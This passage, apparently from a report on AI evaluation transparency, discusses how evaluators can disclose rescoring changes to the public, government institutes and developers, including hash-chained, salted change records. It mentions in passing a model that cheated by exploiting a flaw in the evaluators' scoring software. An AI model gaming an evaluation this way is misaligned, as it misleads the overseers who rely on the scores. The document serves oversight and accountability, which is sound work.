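Evaluators sometimes cannot publish the details of a change. An explanation of why they rescored a biology task might reveal a step in making a weapon, and a description of a flaw in the scoring software could end up in the training data of later models. Under STREAM, developers may leave out sensitive details without losing credit if they give those details to an independent body, such as a government institute, and publish a statement from that body. The statement would be most useful here if it confirmed that the body had compared the original plan with the final scoring.

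ISED Canada's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a post from the country's AI Safety Institute, separates what evaluators tell the public, trusted bodies such as governments, and the developer. Its recommended minimum disclosures do not include preset criteria or deviations from them, but the same three groups would suit a record of changes. Almost everything in the hacking example could be public, including the dates, the number of tasks, both scores and the role of whoever decided on the change. A government institute could also receive the three tasks and the logs.

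Deciding how much to tell the developer is harder. ISED Canada points out that developers may need detailed findings to fix their models. But the flaw in this example is in the evaluators' software, and a developer that knew about it could train a model to exploit it. SecureBio does not give developers the solutions or scoring information for its private tests. The evaluators could similarly tell the developer that its model had cheated, but repair the software before explaining how.

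Evaluators could keep the details of their changes private and still show when they recorded each one. The Evaluation Cards checklist suggests publishing hashes of private plans, and evaluators could do the same for later changes. They would write an entry whenever they altered something and publish its hash the same day. If each entry also contained the hash of the previous one, nobody could later remove or rewrite an entry without causing a mismatch with all the hashes that followed.

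The entries would also need some random text. A test with 40 tasks has only 41 possible whole-number scores, so if an entry contained only the score, anyone could hash all 41 and see which one matched. The evaluators should also commit to a date for opening the record, or name an institute that will open it if they do not. Otherwise they could leave an embarrassing entry sealed indefinitely.

Even a perfect seal does not guarantee that an entry is accurate or that the evaluators recorded every change. For example, they might rescore three tasks without recording it. An institute with the registered plan and the complete run logs could catch this by scoring the 40 tasks itself and comparing its total with the reported one.
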